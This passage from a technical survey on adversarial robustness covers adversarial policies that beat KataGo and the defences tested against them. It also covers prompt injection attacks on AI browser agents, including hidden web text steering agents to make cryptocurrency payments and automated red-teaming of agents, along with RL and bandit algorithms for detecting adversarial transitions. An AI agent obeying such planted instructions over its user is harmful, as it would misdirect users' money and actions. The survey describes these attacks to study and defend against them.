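Attackers already have a financial incentive to exploit AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An estimate of $q$ from before agents could make payments would have missed this incentive.

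### Attacks on Go programs

The most thoroughly studied adversaries come from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained only to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. They won more than 97% of games against it, even when it searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level, but they lose to human amateurs.

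Their most effective strategy is the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the attacker's own. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and the attacker captures it. The attack also beats other superhuman programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out.

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of later defence research. Self-play produces many fights between large groups but very few rings of stones, so the network has too little data to learn about rings, and what it learns from other fights does not carry over. The attacker in effect searched for rare positions, and it found a flaw that millions of ordinary games had not corrected.

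*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, started from positions with rings. The second trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

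They then trained new attackers that could run each defended program's network on any position but could not see its weights. The table gives the defender's search per move, in visits. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Exploits a rule against repeating positions | 512 | 91% |
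| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when that defender used 4,096 visits. But attacks still took less computation than defence. The attacker that won 81% used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, and the one that won 42% used 26%.

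Defending against an attacker that does not adapt was much easier. KataGo's extra training stopped the original attacker from winning. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program robust, if researchers can find varied attacks with less computation.

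*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In games that began with a ring on the board, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. The mixed network clearly handles rings better, but it was not tested against an attacker trained to beat it. Such an attacker might win more often. The vision transformer lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it but only 2.5% to the original one, though with less search.

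### Instructions planted for AI agents

AI agents that read web pages and email also face adversaries. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in that material, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains its browser agent to resist such attacks.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacker can try draft attacks in a simulator, see how the agent would respond and revise them. It also sees the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see. OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that work and repeats the process, much as ATLA alternates between training a policy and its adversary. By December 2025 it had released an agent trained this way to all users of the browser.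 OpenAI published no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It expects attackers to keep adapting and thinks the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

An attacker that knows more than real attackers do can still be a poor one to train against if it keeps repeating similar attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a study in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small language model, then retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, 7,132 from one tool and 4,282 from the other. They tested both copies on 40 tasks where the original model was known to be vulnerable, using three attacks absent from training. The most successful of these hijacked the copy trained on 7,132 attacks in 19 tasks and the copy trained on 4,282 in 11.

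With only 40 tasks, luck could explain much of that gap, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think that the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection added copies rather than new techniques. Their system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for techniques it has not used before. With PIPETTE, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers that kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. As in Go, success against fixed attacks overstates robustness to an attacker that adapts.

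Robots may face the same problem. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), automated attackers and defenders took turns revising their programs for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers had begun to target the newest defence itself.

### Learning which transitions are adversarial

An agent that acts many times doesn't have to decide beforehand whether it has an adversary. Lim and colleagues consider an MDP in which an adversary controls the outcomes of some state-action pairs, while the outcomes of the others are random with fixed, unknown probabilities. The agent isn't told which are which. For each pair, it knows only a set of transition probabilities that an adversary could choose from.

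Lim and colleagues show that treating every outcome as random and letting the data correct any mistakes can fail. Suppose a safe road earns 0.18 per step. One shortcut leads to a junction, from which the agent reaches either a good region that earns 0.25 or a gate. The gate leads either to the good region or to a bad one that earns 0.01. A second shortcut goes straight to the gate.

At first the adversary sends the agent to the good region every time, and the agent tries both shortcuts equally often. The adversary then makes the first shortcut always lead through the gate to the bad region. After the agent has taken this shortcut for another period of the same length, half of all trips through the gate have ended in the good region, so the agent values the gate at 0.13. Half of all trips through the junction have gone straight to the good region, so the agent values the junction at 0.19.

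That is still more than 0.18, so the agent keeps taking a shortcut that now earns 0.01. It wrongly treats the junction and the gate as independent, when the adversary switched both together.

Their algorithm, OLRM, adds an alarm. It starts by assuming that every pair is random and plans with optimistic estimates. After each step, it compares the value of the state it reached with the value it had predicted. For a pair that the agent has tried $n$ times, it sounds the alarm when

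$$\text{total predicted value}-\text{total actual value}\ >\ 5L\sqrt{nS\log\frac{4SAL\tau^2}{\delta}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $L$ the number of steps in a run, $\tau$ the number of steps taken so far and $\delta$ a small allowed probability of error. From then on, the algorithm plans for the worst outcome in the set for that pair.

The alarm works because losses from bad luck and losses from steady sabotage grow at different rates. Random shortfalls partly cancel, so their total grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, while the total of a constant shortfall grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually crosses the threshold. An adversary can avoid the alarm only by keeping its total damage below the threshold. If it does no harm, the alarm does not go off even when the outcomes do not look random, and the agent does not need to change its plan.

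With rewards between 0 and 1, Lim and colleagues prove that over $m$ runs the total regret grows no faster than

$$S\,L^{3/2}\sqrt{Am}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Regret here compares the agent's reward with that of the best worst-case policy for an agent that knows which pairs are adversarial and the true probabilities of the others. The average regret per run therefore halves when the number of runs quadruples. The bound is essentially the same as for a learner in a purely random MDP. In a simulation of the shortcuts, the version of the algorithm for a single endless run earned more than this worst-case policy, while a learner that assumed randomness earned less. Treating every pair as adversarial also did poorly.

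The guarantee needs a finite MDP, true observations and a correct set of possible transitions for each state-action pair. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2017) points out that this set gives the agent a lot of information, because if every pair is adversarial, the agent already knows the worst case and only has to plan for it. Lim and colleagues mention preliminary results for an agent that must choose among nested sets of different sizes, which would relax the requirement for a correct set.

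The agent also has to survive its mistakes. The shortfall on one visit is at most $L$, so the alarm cannot go off until $n$ exceeds $25S\log(4SAL\tau^2/\delta)$. With 10 states, 3 actions, runs of 100 steps, 100,000 steps taken and $\delta=0.05$, that requires about 8,900 visits to the same state-action pair. This may be acceptable for software that makes many low-stakes decisions, but not for a robot that breaks the first time it falls.

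### The best of both worlds

The idea for the alarm came from a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among $K$ options and sees only the reward of the one it picks. Regret is the total reward of the best single option in hindsight minus the agent's total. If the rewards are random, a good algorithm's regret over $n$ rounds grows as $\log n/\Delta$ for each inferior option, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best option's average reward and that option's. If an adversary sets the rewards, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{Kn}$.

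For two options whose average rewards differ by 0.3, the regret over a million rounds is about 46 by the first formula and 1,400 by the second, ignoring constants. Assuming an adversary when there is none can therefore greatly increase regret. But an algorithm designed only for random rewards may have regret proportional to $n$ against an adversary.

"Best of both worlds" algorithms achieve both rates without advance information about which case applies. Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins introduced the first in 2012. It starts by assuming random rewards, checks whether the results are consistent with that, and switches permanently to an adversarial method if they are not. Its regret grows as a power of $\log n$ for random rewards and as $\sqrt{Kn}$, up to logarithmic factors, for adversarial ones. Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin later introduced an algorithm that uses one update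 rule throughout. It matches the best possible rates in both cases up to constant factors, provided that a single option is best in the random case.

Regret in hindsight takes the attacks that occurred as given, so when the adversary responds to the agent, it ignores that the agent may have provoked them. In the earlier example, the attacker stays away unless the agent follows its sensor more than 53% of the time. Without attacks, following earns 0.3 more per round than waiting, so a bandit algorithm follows more and more often until the attacks begin. Low regret guarantees the agent nearly the 0.6 per round that it would earn by always waiting, but not the 0.76 that it could earn by deliberately staying below the attacker's threshold.

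Ghai and colleagues' method also avoids deciding in advance whether disturbances are random or adversarial. It has the same weakness, because its guarantee also concerns regret in hindsight. They note that the general problem with nonlinear dynamics is provably intractable.

In 2021 Tiancheng Jin, Longbo Huang and Haipeng Luo extended best-of-both-worlds guarantees to MDPs with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. Over $m$ runs, their algorithm's regret grows as a power of $\log m$ if the rewards are random, and roughly as $\sqrt m$ if an adversary chooses them. The guarantees require that the transition probabilities stay fixed and that the agent observes the true state, so they cover an adversary who changes the rewards, but not one who pushes the robot or falsifies its sensors.
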